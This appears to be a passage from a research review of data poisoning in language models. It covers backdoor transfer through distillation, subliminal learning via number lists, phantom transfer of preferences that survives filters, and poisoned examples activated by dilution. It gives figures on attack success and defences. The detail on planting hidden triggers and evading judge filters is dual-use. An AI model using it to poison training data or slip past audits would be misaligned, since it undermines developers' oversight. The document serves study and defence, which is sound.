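Fu and colleagues then replaced the teacher's probabilities with averaged ones that were the same for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt. The trigger then had almost no effect on the student. This is the most direct evidence that the backdoor passes to the student through the difference between the teacher's probabilities for the two versions.

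Their defence uses the same idea. It replaces unusual words in a prompt with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for both versions. Wherever the probabilities differ too much, the student learns from the reworded version. This cut attack success from 89.2% to 15.0%. But the defence looks for triggers among uncommon words, so it would probably miss De Muri and colleagues' composite trigger. It also requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

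Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found that how much information a student receives per token affects how quickly it picks up the teacher's backdoor. Their teacher reliably refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The student trained on 1,000 clean prompts and ten triggered ones. After 12 passes through the data, attack success exceeded 40% when the student received feedback on its 4 or 16 most likely tokens, but was still near zero when it received feedback only on the token it had chosen. In other runs, the backdoor eventually emerged with single-token feedback too, so limiting feedback in this way delays the backdoor but does not prevent it.

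The students in Luo and colleagues' experiments also became safer on ordinary tests. In one case, triggered prompts made up 3% of the data and the attack succeeded about 67% of the time, but the student answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

### What a developer can expect from text alone

A developer who rents a generator and receives only its text is fairly well protected against a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the prompts. Broad changes to the generator, such as those from training on a benchmark, can still pass to the developer's model through the text, so that model's good score on the benchmark may partly reflect the generator's training. Searching the generated text for benchmark questions won't reveal this.

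The protection is less certain for adversarial training data, because the generator often writes the prompts as well as the answers. The studies above took their instruction prompts from existing datasets and didn't test whether a poisoned generator writes its own trigger into prompts. An outsider could also plant triggers in a public collection of attacks that the generator expands. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, 150 to 200 triggered prompts were enough, while a pipeline like Google's has thousands of examples.

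Filters on the answers would catch some of these backdoors. If the planted behaviour is to obey harmful requests, a check like the one in the Gemini pipeline, which discards answers where the attack worked, should remove most of the poisoned examples. A refusal backdoor is harder to spot because refusing is the right answer to many adversarial prompts, so the poisoned examples would look like good ones. In ordinary instruction data, by contrast, a refusal to suggest holiday destinations looks odd.

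A developer who downloads a generator can train a student on its text or its logits. Text is safer if the generator's origin is uncertain, and in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments it passed on benchmark knowledge just as well as logits did. But using text offers little protection if the prompts come from the same untrusted source as the generator.

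## Traits carried by text that does not mention them

A teacher model's text can pass on a preference that no reader could detect in it. In the best-known experiment, a student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls after training only on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in July 2025. *Nature* published their study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

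### The number-list experiment

In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher and the student begin as copies of the same model. The teacher gets a standing instruction that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. It then continues thousands of short lists of random numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction. Finally, the researchers ask the student in many ways to name its favourite animal.

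*Subliminal Learning* (Willison, 2025) gives an example in which an owl-loving teacher model extends the list 693, 738, 556 with 347 and 982. GPT-4.1 names the dolphin as its favourite animal before training on such lists and the owl afterwards. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that, overall, the teacher's students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

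Cloud and colleagues ran a control to test whether the student was only learning which numbers the teacher used most often. They shuffled the numbers across all the replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the prompts. Tang and colleagues note that this sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model to be broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully on many subjects. Students trained on number lists it generated inherited the tendency, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

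In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) measured how much cheating at computer chess spread from a teacher model to its students. The teacher, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, cheated by tampering with the game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that had not been made to cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. However, the students were trained by logit distillation, not on text alone.

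The effect usually fails when the two models have different origins. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with a skill. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, and its answers to unrelated questions raised a Qwen student's accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family reached 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%. Nemotron could certainly learn the skill, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%. (Some preferences do cross between model families through ordinary prose, as a later section explains.)

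### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. In the theorem, a teacher and a student start with identical weights (parameters). The teacher's weights then change by a small amount d, perhaps because someone trained the teacher to like owls. The student takes one small training step, on any inputs, to make its outputs more like the teacher's.

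For a small change, the teacher's outputs on those inputs shift by about J·d, where J is a table showing how much each output responds to each weight. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its step is

s = η · Jᵀ · J · d

where η is a small positive learning rate and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together weight by weight and add up the results:

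s · d = η · |J·d|²

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If the teacher's change was a training step that strengthened a trait, the student's step also strengthens that trait or leaves it unchanged. This holds to first order, ignoring effects that become negligible as the steps get smaller.

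A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how a trait can pass through unrelated data. Suppose its preference for owls is 2a + b and its output on a number prompt is a − 3b. The teacher trains on owls, and the student trains only on the teacher's number output.

| Model | a | b | Owl score (2a + b) | Number output (a − 3b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Teacher after owl training | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.5 | −2.1 |
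| Student after one step | 0.99 | 1.03 | 3.01 | −2.1 |

The student lowers its number output by 0.1 to match the teacher, and its owl score rises from 3 to 3.01, only a fiftieth of the teacher's increase. Its weight a moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the change in b more than offsets this. If the student also had to match a second output that depended on a and b in a different proportion, only the teacher's exact weights would fit both, and the student would eventually acquire the whole preference for owls.

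Suppose a model from a different family has the number output a + 3b. Lowering that output by 0.1 in the same way reduces both weights, and the owl score falls to 2.95. The theorem neither rules out this fall nor gives a reason to expect a gain, because the two models' weights serve different functions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by treating the teacher as a random network that turns a preference into arbitrary shifts in its numbers. Only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from those shifts.

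The theorem doesn't fully cover the experiments. It doesn't strictly apply to the owl teacher, whose preference came from an added instruction rather than changed weights. Real training also takes thousands of steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change, especially if the teacher's weights have moved far from the starting point.

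In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested subliminal learning over many training steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. Training the teacher on the digits also changed its extra outputs, because all the outputs shared the same underlying layers. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise alone. It recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

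At 78% of the training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed just the part of each update that pointed this way, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This weak alignment, repeated over many steps, was therefore enough to teach the student most of what it learned about digits.

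Identical starting weights make transfer likely, but they aren't necessary. Tang and colleagues found statistically detectable but far weaker transfer between small models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their training data. Among students that beat every control, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 0.8 points, compared with 35.3 points when teacher and student were the same model.

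### What the numbers carry

The theorem doesn't show which numbers in the lists matter. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the effect to *divergence tokens*, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. An owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher might continue a list with the same eight numbers but choose a different ninth. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that hiding these positions from the student during training removed most of the effect.

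Zur and colleagues earlier proposed that particular numbers are tied to particular animals, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transferred when they excluded such numbers.

But simple frequencies can matter in some models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its replies. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The signal probably doesn't take the same form in every model.

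Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not what it changes in the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the change is mostly a single *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between the teacher's internal activity with and without the instruction to love an animal.

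They tested this by intervening on both models. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its lists, but keeping the instruction, eliminated nearly all the effect on students. Adding the vector to a teacher with no instruction produced lists that passed on the preference. The students had developed a similar vector, and cancelling it removed more than half of their new preference.

This account also explains why some preferences don't transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences transferred to a student. The account suggests why the effect rarely crosses between models, too. The vector changes the teacher's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model, so another model can't reconstruct the vector from the lists.

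In Morgulis and Hewitt's *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the teacher's bias came directly from a trained vector. The students acquired biases several words long, and a new vector trained on the generated data closely resembled the original. These results support Blank and colleagues' account, at least for teachers whose trait comes from a vector.

A single vector explains skills less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the letter-counting task. It raised accuracy to 48.8%, while their best student reached 59.8%. On counts larger than those the teacher was trained on, the student was right 11.1% of the time, and the model with the vector added was never right. But they added the vector at only one layer and one position, so a more elaborate version might do better. Blank and colleagues don't claim that a vector explains the whole effect.

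The student may acquire something closer to a topic than an opinion. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. The first group named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for other traits. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

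### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nearly all the experiments on open models used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's *rank* limits how many independent directions it can change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536.

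In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning in open models is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists at different LoRA ranks. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, weakened at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

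*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that much of this pattern came from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference best. A student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% with full fine-tuning.

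Whether full fine-tuning passed on the preference depended on the number of different lists. With 500,000 different lists, the preference passed strongly to fully fine-tuned students too. Repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists. With more examples or fewer adjustable weights, the simplest way to fit the lists may be to adopt the preference that produced them.

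Subliminal learning isn't an artifact of LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce at the dataset sizes most researchers have used. Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer at each rank, so their figures show how large the effect can get. A developer who chose settings for other reasons might see less of it.

Nief and colleagues also found, in a result that still stands, that the preference often appears only when the student runs with the same standing instructions it had during training. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with its usual instructions, which identify it as Qwen, but in only 12.9% with none. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Activating the LoRA correction only where the word "Qwen" appeared recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles. This dependence is a weak safeguard, because developers commonly train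 a model with the instructions it will have in use. An auditor who tests the model without those instructions could also miss the preference.

### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Number lists are very different from adversarial training data, which is mostly ordinary language. In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues studied a closer case, in which the teacher model only reworded sentences it was given. Both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano.

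The researchers started with 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as a description of how microscopes work. A teacher model instructed to love a particular animal paraphrased each sentence many times. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1 and contained no words associated with the animal. The student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

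In another test, the original sentences insulted the teacher's favourite animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often this teacher's students chose the animal than students of a teacher with no preference did.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences expressing dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
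| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

The insults made almost no difference. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change from the original model, so merely mentioning dolphins wasn't the cause.

That last result also limits what the experiment shows about hostile text. If the insults could make the student dislike dolphins, the neutral teacher's students should have liked dolphins less, and they didn't. Paraphrasing is a mechanical task that apparently doesn't change the student's opinions. The experiment therefore shows only that contradictory content fails to block a preference when the content has no influence of its own. Text that did change the student's opinions might still counteract the preference.

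The strict filtering still let some errors through. A third model rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases of unrelated sentences, and a manual check found that 0.3% of the accepted dolphin insults had become milder or positive. So few cases probably can't explain an 18-point rise. However, no human checked more generally whether the paraphrases were faithful, and the effect was large for only two of the five animals.

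### When the generator writes attacks

None of these studies used adversarial training data. In Google's pipeline, however, a model rewrites a small number of successful attacks for thousands of new scenarios, much as Gisler and colleagues' teacher reworded each of 1,000 sentences at least 15 times. Such rewriting could carry a trait even if a reviewer approved every example.

This effect probably requires the generator and the target model to start from the same weights, or very similar ones. The risk is therefore relatively low for a team that uses a Qwen generator to train a model from another family, and higher for a large developer that uses one version of its own model to train the next. For example, GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, and GPT-5.6 trained on its attacks, so they would meet this condition if GPT-5.6 also descends from GPT-5.5's weights.

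For a hidden trait to transfer, the target model must also learn to imitate what the generator wrote. Gisler and colleagues trained their student models to reproduce the paraphrases but not the accompanying prompts. In most adversarial training the attack is in the prompt, so a hidden trait is more likely to pass through the safe replies. The attack text would matter more if a developer trained a new attacker model on an older one's output.

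Google's method for generating safe replies already resembles the owl experiment. A model writes each reply after seeing a warning, and Gemini then trains on the reply without the warning so that it learns the caution the warning produces. Subliminal learning suggests that Gemini might also pick up any side effects of the warning, such as a general reluctance to help, even if every reply looks sensible, though nobody appears to have tested this.

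The amount and variety of data would also matter. Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned students needed far more examples to show an effect than the thousands in a set like Google's, but a developer using LoRA could see one from 10,000. These figures are for data that came only from one biased teacher, and mixing in other data can change the result, as described in a later section.

In reinforcement learning, the target model does not imitate the generator's text, but the model that scores its answers may still influence it. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a favourite animal scored invented words or numbers written by student models. The student's preference shifted towards that animal in 17 of 46 usable settings. The shifts were small and rarely changed the student's answers, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different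 model family. The judge's score was also the probability it assigned to the student's text, which carries much more information than a verdict on whether an attack succeeded.

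## A hidden preference that survives data filters

A preference hidden in number lists usually transfers only weakly to a student from another model family. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists, generated by a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Preferences transfer between families far more easily through ordinary prose, even after filters have removed their visible signs. Draganov and colleagues call this *phantom transfer*.

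### How the researchers made the data

The teacher model gets a standing instruction to favour a subject, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and to let this influence its answers. It then answers everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset in as few words as possible. Short answers contain less text that could carry the preference, so any trace should be easier to find.

Next, the researchers remove answers that refer to the subject. A word filter for Catholicism covers "pope" and "rosary", and also general words such as "justice" and "honor". A judge model that knows the subject and the method then scores each remaining answer for hidden sympathy. In *subliminal learning across models* (2025), the team's first blog post on the method, the judge scored every answer three times, and the team discarded any answer that scored above zero even once.

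The data left after filtering looks ordinary. In one pro-Catholic dataset, the world's most famous painter is Leonardo da Vinci and the capital of Spain is Madrid. A few hints survive. The blog post mentions a dataset favouring New York in which the solution to climate change is more public transport, and a pro-Stalin one in which the phrase "forging ahead" keeps appearing.

Other models, the students, then train on these answers. Afterwards, each student answers 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, historical leader or country. The attack success rate is the share of answers that name the teacher's subject.

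### Which students acquired the preference

| Teacher | Subject | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Gemma-3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Gemma-3 | Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma-3 | Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 | United Kingdom | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
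| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

After training on clean short answers, the same students named these subjects well under 1% of the time. The average success rate was 51% with Gemma-3's data and 37% with GPT-4.1's, or 44% overall. Draganov and colleagues give the Gemma-3 figure as the average over 32 runs.

Gemma-3's data worked about as well on GPT-4.1 as on Gemma-3 itself, so the effect can't depend on shared starting weights. GPT-4.1's data was much more effective on GPT-4.1 than on most other students, so ordinary subliminal learning may have contributed to that result.

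GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset. Models trained on its data almost never named Stalin as a favourite, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rate of negative mentions of Stalin reached 61%, compared with 9% after training on clean data. Perhaps GPT-4.1's own training made it bad at expressing admiration for Stalin. Gemma-3's pro-Stalin data worked better, but its success rate ranged from 2% in OLMo-2 to 65% in GPT-4.1 Mini.

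The researchers also tested 30 public figures, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the teacher and three sizes of Gemma-3 as students. In the largest student, with 27 billion parameters, 11 of the 30 figures gained at least 10 percentage points. Neil Armstrong gained 54 and Marie Curie 46, while George Orwell and Pablo Picasso gained nothing. In each of the two smaller students, only six figures gained at least 10 points. Figures that a student already preferred tended to gain more, but prior preference predicted gains poorly in the largest model. For example, that model preferred Richard Feynman to most of the others before training, but he gained only 2 points.

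Draganov and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their summary that the attack works regardless of the teacher, the student or the subject. An attacker who chose a subject at random would often fail, but one who could test several subjects first would probably find one that worked.

A stated favourite is also a narrow measure. It changes only when the subject becomes the student's first choice, so Picasso may have moved up the student's ranking without becoming its favourite. And a model that names Catholicism as its favourite religion in five words won't necessarily favour Catholics when it gives advice or ranks job applicants. In another experiment, which tested something other than favourites, a Llama student trained on 5,000 poisoned answers claimed to be conscious in 56% of tests, compared with 16% after training on clean data.

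The poisoned data's one visible side effect was a lower score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers, but 23% to 36% after training on its poisoned ones. The drop was much smaller with GPT-4.1's data. A developer without a clean version of the dataset to compare against might blame the drop on the short answers.

### What the filters changed

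The researchers first checked that their filters worked on known attacks. Both the word-frequency filter and the judge model caught every example of an ordinary backdoor that relied on an odd inserted word. The judge also caught two attacks that hide information in the choice of a harmless reply, but only after it was given a full description of the method. No version of either filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned answers from phantom transfer.

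The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named each subject after training on what was left of Gemma-3's data. The first row is a control in which the researchers deleted a random 10% of the answers.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, clean data for comparison | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
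| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four embedding-outlier methods (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

A word-frequency filter deletes every answer containing a word that is unusually common in the suspect dataset. Even with a matching clean dataset for comparison, it caught only 4% to 5% of the poisoned answers, about the same share it would delete by mistake from clean data. Much of what it caught was computer code, which it flagged because of the formatting.

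In the basic version of the filter, a judge model reads up to 1,000 examples, describes anything suspicious and then checks the answers one by one. It flagged at most about 1% of the poisoned answers, and 7.8% of the answers in a clean dataset. In the stronger version, the researchers told the judge which subject the teacher favoured and how they had made the data. This judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8%, including an answer that named "choir" as a rhyme for "fire" and "spire".

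*Paraphrasing.* Another model reworded every answer. Across four students and four subjects, the average success rate was 36%, compared with 56% for random deletion. Paraphrasing removed about a third of the effect on average, and more than two thirds for Reagan in the table above. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal, which understates the reduction from paraphrasing.

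*Embedding outliers.* Four published methods, including activation clustering and isolation forest, represent each answer as a list of numbers and look for outliers. They had little effect. Such methods usually rely on poisoned answers being a minority, but here every answer came from the biased teacher, so their failure is not very surprising.

The researchers trained a small Gemma model as a classifier, using 12,000 clean answers and 12,000 poisoned answers for each of the four subjects. It sorted new answers into the correct group out of five 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely, but the other three still worked. No real defender would have this classifier, because training it requires examples of the poison it is meant to detect.

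Small differences in the table mean little because results varied widely between runs. For example, OLMo-2 named Stalin in 2% of answers with the full pro-Stalin dataset and in 35% after a random tenth of the data was deleted, though such a deletion should hardly matter.

### The share of poison and the kind of question

Most of these datasets contained only poisoned answers. In the blog post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues report that a mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The percentage of poisoned answers mattered, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered for backdoors.

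A commenter on the blog post offered a good explanation for the difference. Souly and colleagues' clean documents never contained the trigger, so training on them did not weaken the response to it. Phantom transfer changes the student's general attitudes, and training on every clean answer moves those attitudes back towards normal.

A backdoor version of the attack fits this explanation. The researchers told Gemma-3 to favour Reagan when rewording the requests and Catholicism when answering them. After filtering, they mixed 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones. Students then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. The clean pairs didn't cancel the effect because they lacked the hidden association with Reagan. The reverse attack, from Catholicism to Reagan, worked much less well.

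Poisoned answers to open-ended requests transferred the preference well, while poisoned answers to closed ones transferred it much less. To measure how open-ended each Alpaca request was, the researchers had a model score it from 0 to 1 for how many different answers would be acceptable. "Who wrote the book Alice in Wonderland?" scores low, and a request to describe a scary situation scores high.

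According to the 2026 blog post, a dataset made up of half poisoned answers to open-ended questions and half clean answers had no effect, but replacing the clean half with poisoned answers to closed questions made the attack work. An answer like "Lewis Carroll" doesn't obviously convey admiration for the Catholic Church. Another commenter suspected that such answers don't convey it, and that the clean answers had been suppressing the effect of the open-ended ones.

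This makes dilution a possible defence, but it requires a large supply of data from a source the developer trusts. A developer with that much trusted data might not need the generator.

Using two teachers is less promising. When GPT-4.1 Mini trained on an equal mixture of answers from Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, it still named the United Kingdom in 44% of cases, Reagan in 22% and Catholicism in 44%. But both teachers had the same preference, which would be unlikely unless the same attacker had influenced both.

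### What the poison might be

Most of the effect remained even after the informed judge deleted anything it could connect with the subject, down to a rhyme. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a few revealing answers got past the filters and caused the whole effect. Stricter filtering did make some difference in the first experiments. After the judge cleaned the pro-Catholic data, students named Catholicism less often and Eastern Orthodoxy more often. If hints are responsible for the remaining effect, they must be too faint or too widespread for a judge to catch when reading one answer at a time.

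Paraphrasing reduced the effect by about a third, which suggests that the exact choice of words carries part of the signal, as it might if certain tokens were tied to certain subjects inside the model. If wording carried all of it, paraphrasing should have removed the preference. However, the test was weaker than it sounds, because answers this short leave little to reword and their content survives almost intact. For example, one paraphrase changed the steps "Idea, Outline, Draft, Edit, Publish" to "Concept, Outline, Draft, Revise, Publish".

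Another idea is that the student absorbs a steering vector, as Blank and colleagues later found for subliminal learning. To test it, Draganov and colleagues built a similar vector for Gemma-3 and used it in place of the teacher's instruction. The vector had an obvious effect on the text. For example, one answer was that people visit the zoo to observe the beauty of God's creation. Yet students trained on this unfiltered data named the subject, or something close to it, in less than 20% of answers in most settings and never more than 26%. The researchers found this confusing. It is evidence against the idea that openly favourable text transfers the preference, but another way of building the vector might have succeeded.

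The researchers suggest that models from different families learn many of the same associations from human writing. A writer who admires Britain makes slightly different choices from one who doesn't, and any model trained on enough text picks up the pattern. In the comments on the 2025 blog post, one of the researchers suggested that each token in the training data nudges the student slightly, and that these nudges mostly cancel out with ordinary data but add up with a biased teacher.

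This would explain the transfer between families and the strength of open-ended questions, which give the teacher more choices. It would also explain the near misses. Students trained on pro-Stalin data often chose Lenin, and students trained on pro-British data sometimes chose Ireland. After training on Gemma-3's data, OLMo-2 named Catholicism in 42% of its answers, and Catholicism or another Christian answer in 92%.

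If the nudges in many answers together can shift the student, an investigator who examines many answers together should be able to detect them. A commenter on the 2025 blog post gave Claude Opus 4.5 a copy of the post with the subjects blacked out, along with 1,000 answers from each dataset. Claude identified New York, Stalin and the United Kingdom but missed Catholicism and Reagan. The researchers had run a similar test without explaining subliminal learning, and Claude had found only Stalin of those three subjects.

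Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, turned this into a systematic test. They used a standard tool to convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed

signature = (1/n) · Σ [φ(aᵢ) − φ(cᵢ)]

Here n is the number of answers, φ gives the embedding, aᵢ is the dataset's answer to question i, and cᵢ is a clean model's answer to the same question. With several clean models, φ(cᵢ) is the average embedding of their answers. They then looked for the topics closest to the signature.

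Averaging makes this work. Suppose the preference shifts each answer's embedding by a twentieth of the usual random variation between answers, which no filter could detect in a single answer. Averaging over 10,000 answers shrinks the random variation by a factor of 100 but leaves the shift unchanged, so the shift becomes five times as large as the remaining variation.

When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the 20 words closest to the signature included one related to the true subject in 97% of cases and one related to a wrong subject in 7%. When the teacher was unknown and the clean answers came from other models, the true subject appeared in 57% of cases and a wrong one in 11%. Identifying the subject is difficult partly because each teacher expresses the same preference in different words. The words closest to GPT-4.1's pro-British signature included "telly"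 and "bloke", while Gemma-3's included "antiques" and "literary".

So the claim that nobody can filter out phantom transfer holds for filters that judge each answer separately. A developer who suspects a whole dataset can sometimes detect the bias and discard the dataset. However, Jürß and Liò tested only fully poisoned datasets with one bias each, and their method confused Reagan with Stalin and New York with the United Kingdom. It also detects the topic of a bias but not the attitude towards that topic, so a dataset that criticised Catholicism might look the same as one that praised it.

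### Where adversarial examples leave room for a preference

Another experiment comes closer to adversarial training because its data included hostile behaviour. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate about 1,000 records of an AI agent at work, some of which included harmful steps such as slowing down another user's program. Dixit trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these records, then measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario unrelated to them.

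| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Records written without harmful steps, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Records written without harmful steps, by Claude | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful steps made no difference. Dixit concludes that the bad disposition was spread throughout the records. But more than half of the increase also appeared with Gemini's harmless records, so only about 9 points can come from the hostile instructions. Even those might come from the gaps that the deleted steps left in the records. The experiment used only one student model and one test prompt.

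Neither study trained a model on attacks paired with safe replies, so what follows is inference. Labels for an attack detector should carry very little of a generator's preferences, because each has one right answer. Stock refusals are similar. A summary of a poisoned email is somewhat more open-ended, because the model chooses what to mention and how to phrase it. Long replies that decline part of a request and then explain, advise or suggest an alternative are the most like Alpaca's open-ended requests, especially on political or moral subjects. The example runs that a teacher writes in *CoER* may be similarly open-ended. Dixit's records contained tool calls and no free text, but an agent also has plenty of freedom in choosing which tool to use next.

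The attacks are usually the most open-ended text in the training set. The target model doesn't learn to reproduce them in ordinary fine-tuning, but the Reagan backdoor shows that a hidden slant in the requests can become part of a trigger.

Dilution would depend on how a developer uses the examples. A few thousand of them in a much larger mixture of trusted data would probably have little effect on the model's general preferences. The risk is higher if the developer fine-tunes on them in a separate final step, where a single generator may have written nearly every answer in the training data.

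## Clean examples that make poisoned ones take effect

Adding clean examples usually weakens poison, as in phantom transfer, or makes little difference, as with Souly and colleagues' backdoors. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported an exception in which poisoned examples that did nothing on their own planted a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

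### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment adapts the number-list test of subliminal learning, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. The teacher, instructed to answer only in German, continued 5,000 number lists in response to requests that mentioned a user called Michael. A filter kept only numbers, so the student never saw any German. The researchers then asked the student ten everyday questions, with and without the name Michael.

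A student trained on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added lists that the original model had continued for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists in the mixture, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The extra training steps that come with more data don't alone explain the result. When the researchers trained a student on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, it never answered in German. Using more poisoned lists also had little effect. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of answers were in German, and these were about as common with names the student had never seen as with Michael.

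The researchers also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers to Michael was 0% when none of the lists were poisoned, rose to 58.7% when 30% were, and fell to 0% when all were. A second set of runs peaked at 46% when 35% of the lists were poisoned, so the exact height and position of the peak are uncertain.

Filtering out only some of the poisoned data can therefore make it more harmful. A developer who started with 30,000 poisoned lists and replaced 70% of them with clean ones would turn a dataset from which a model learns nothing into one that gives it a backdoor.

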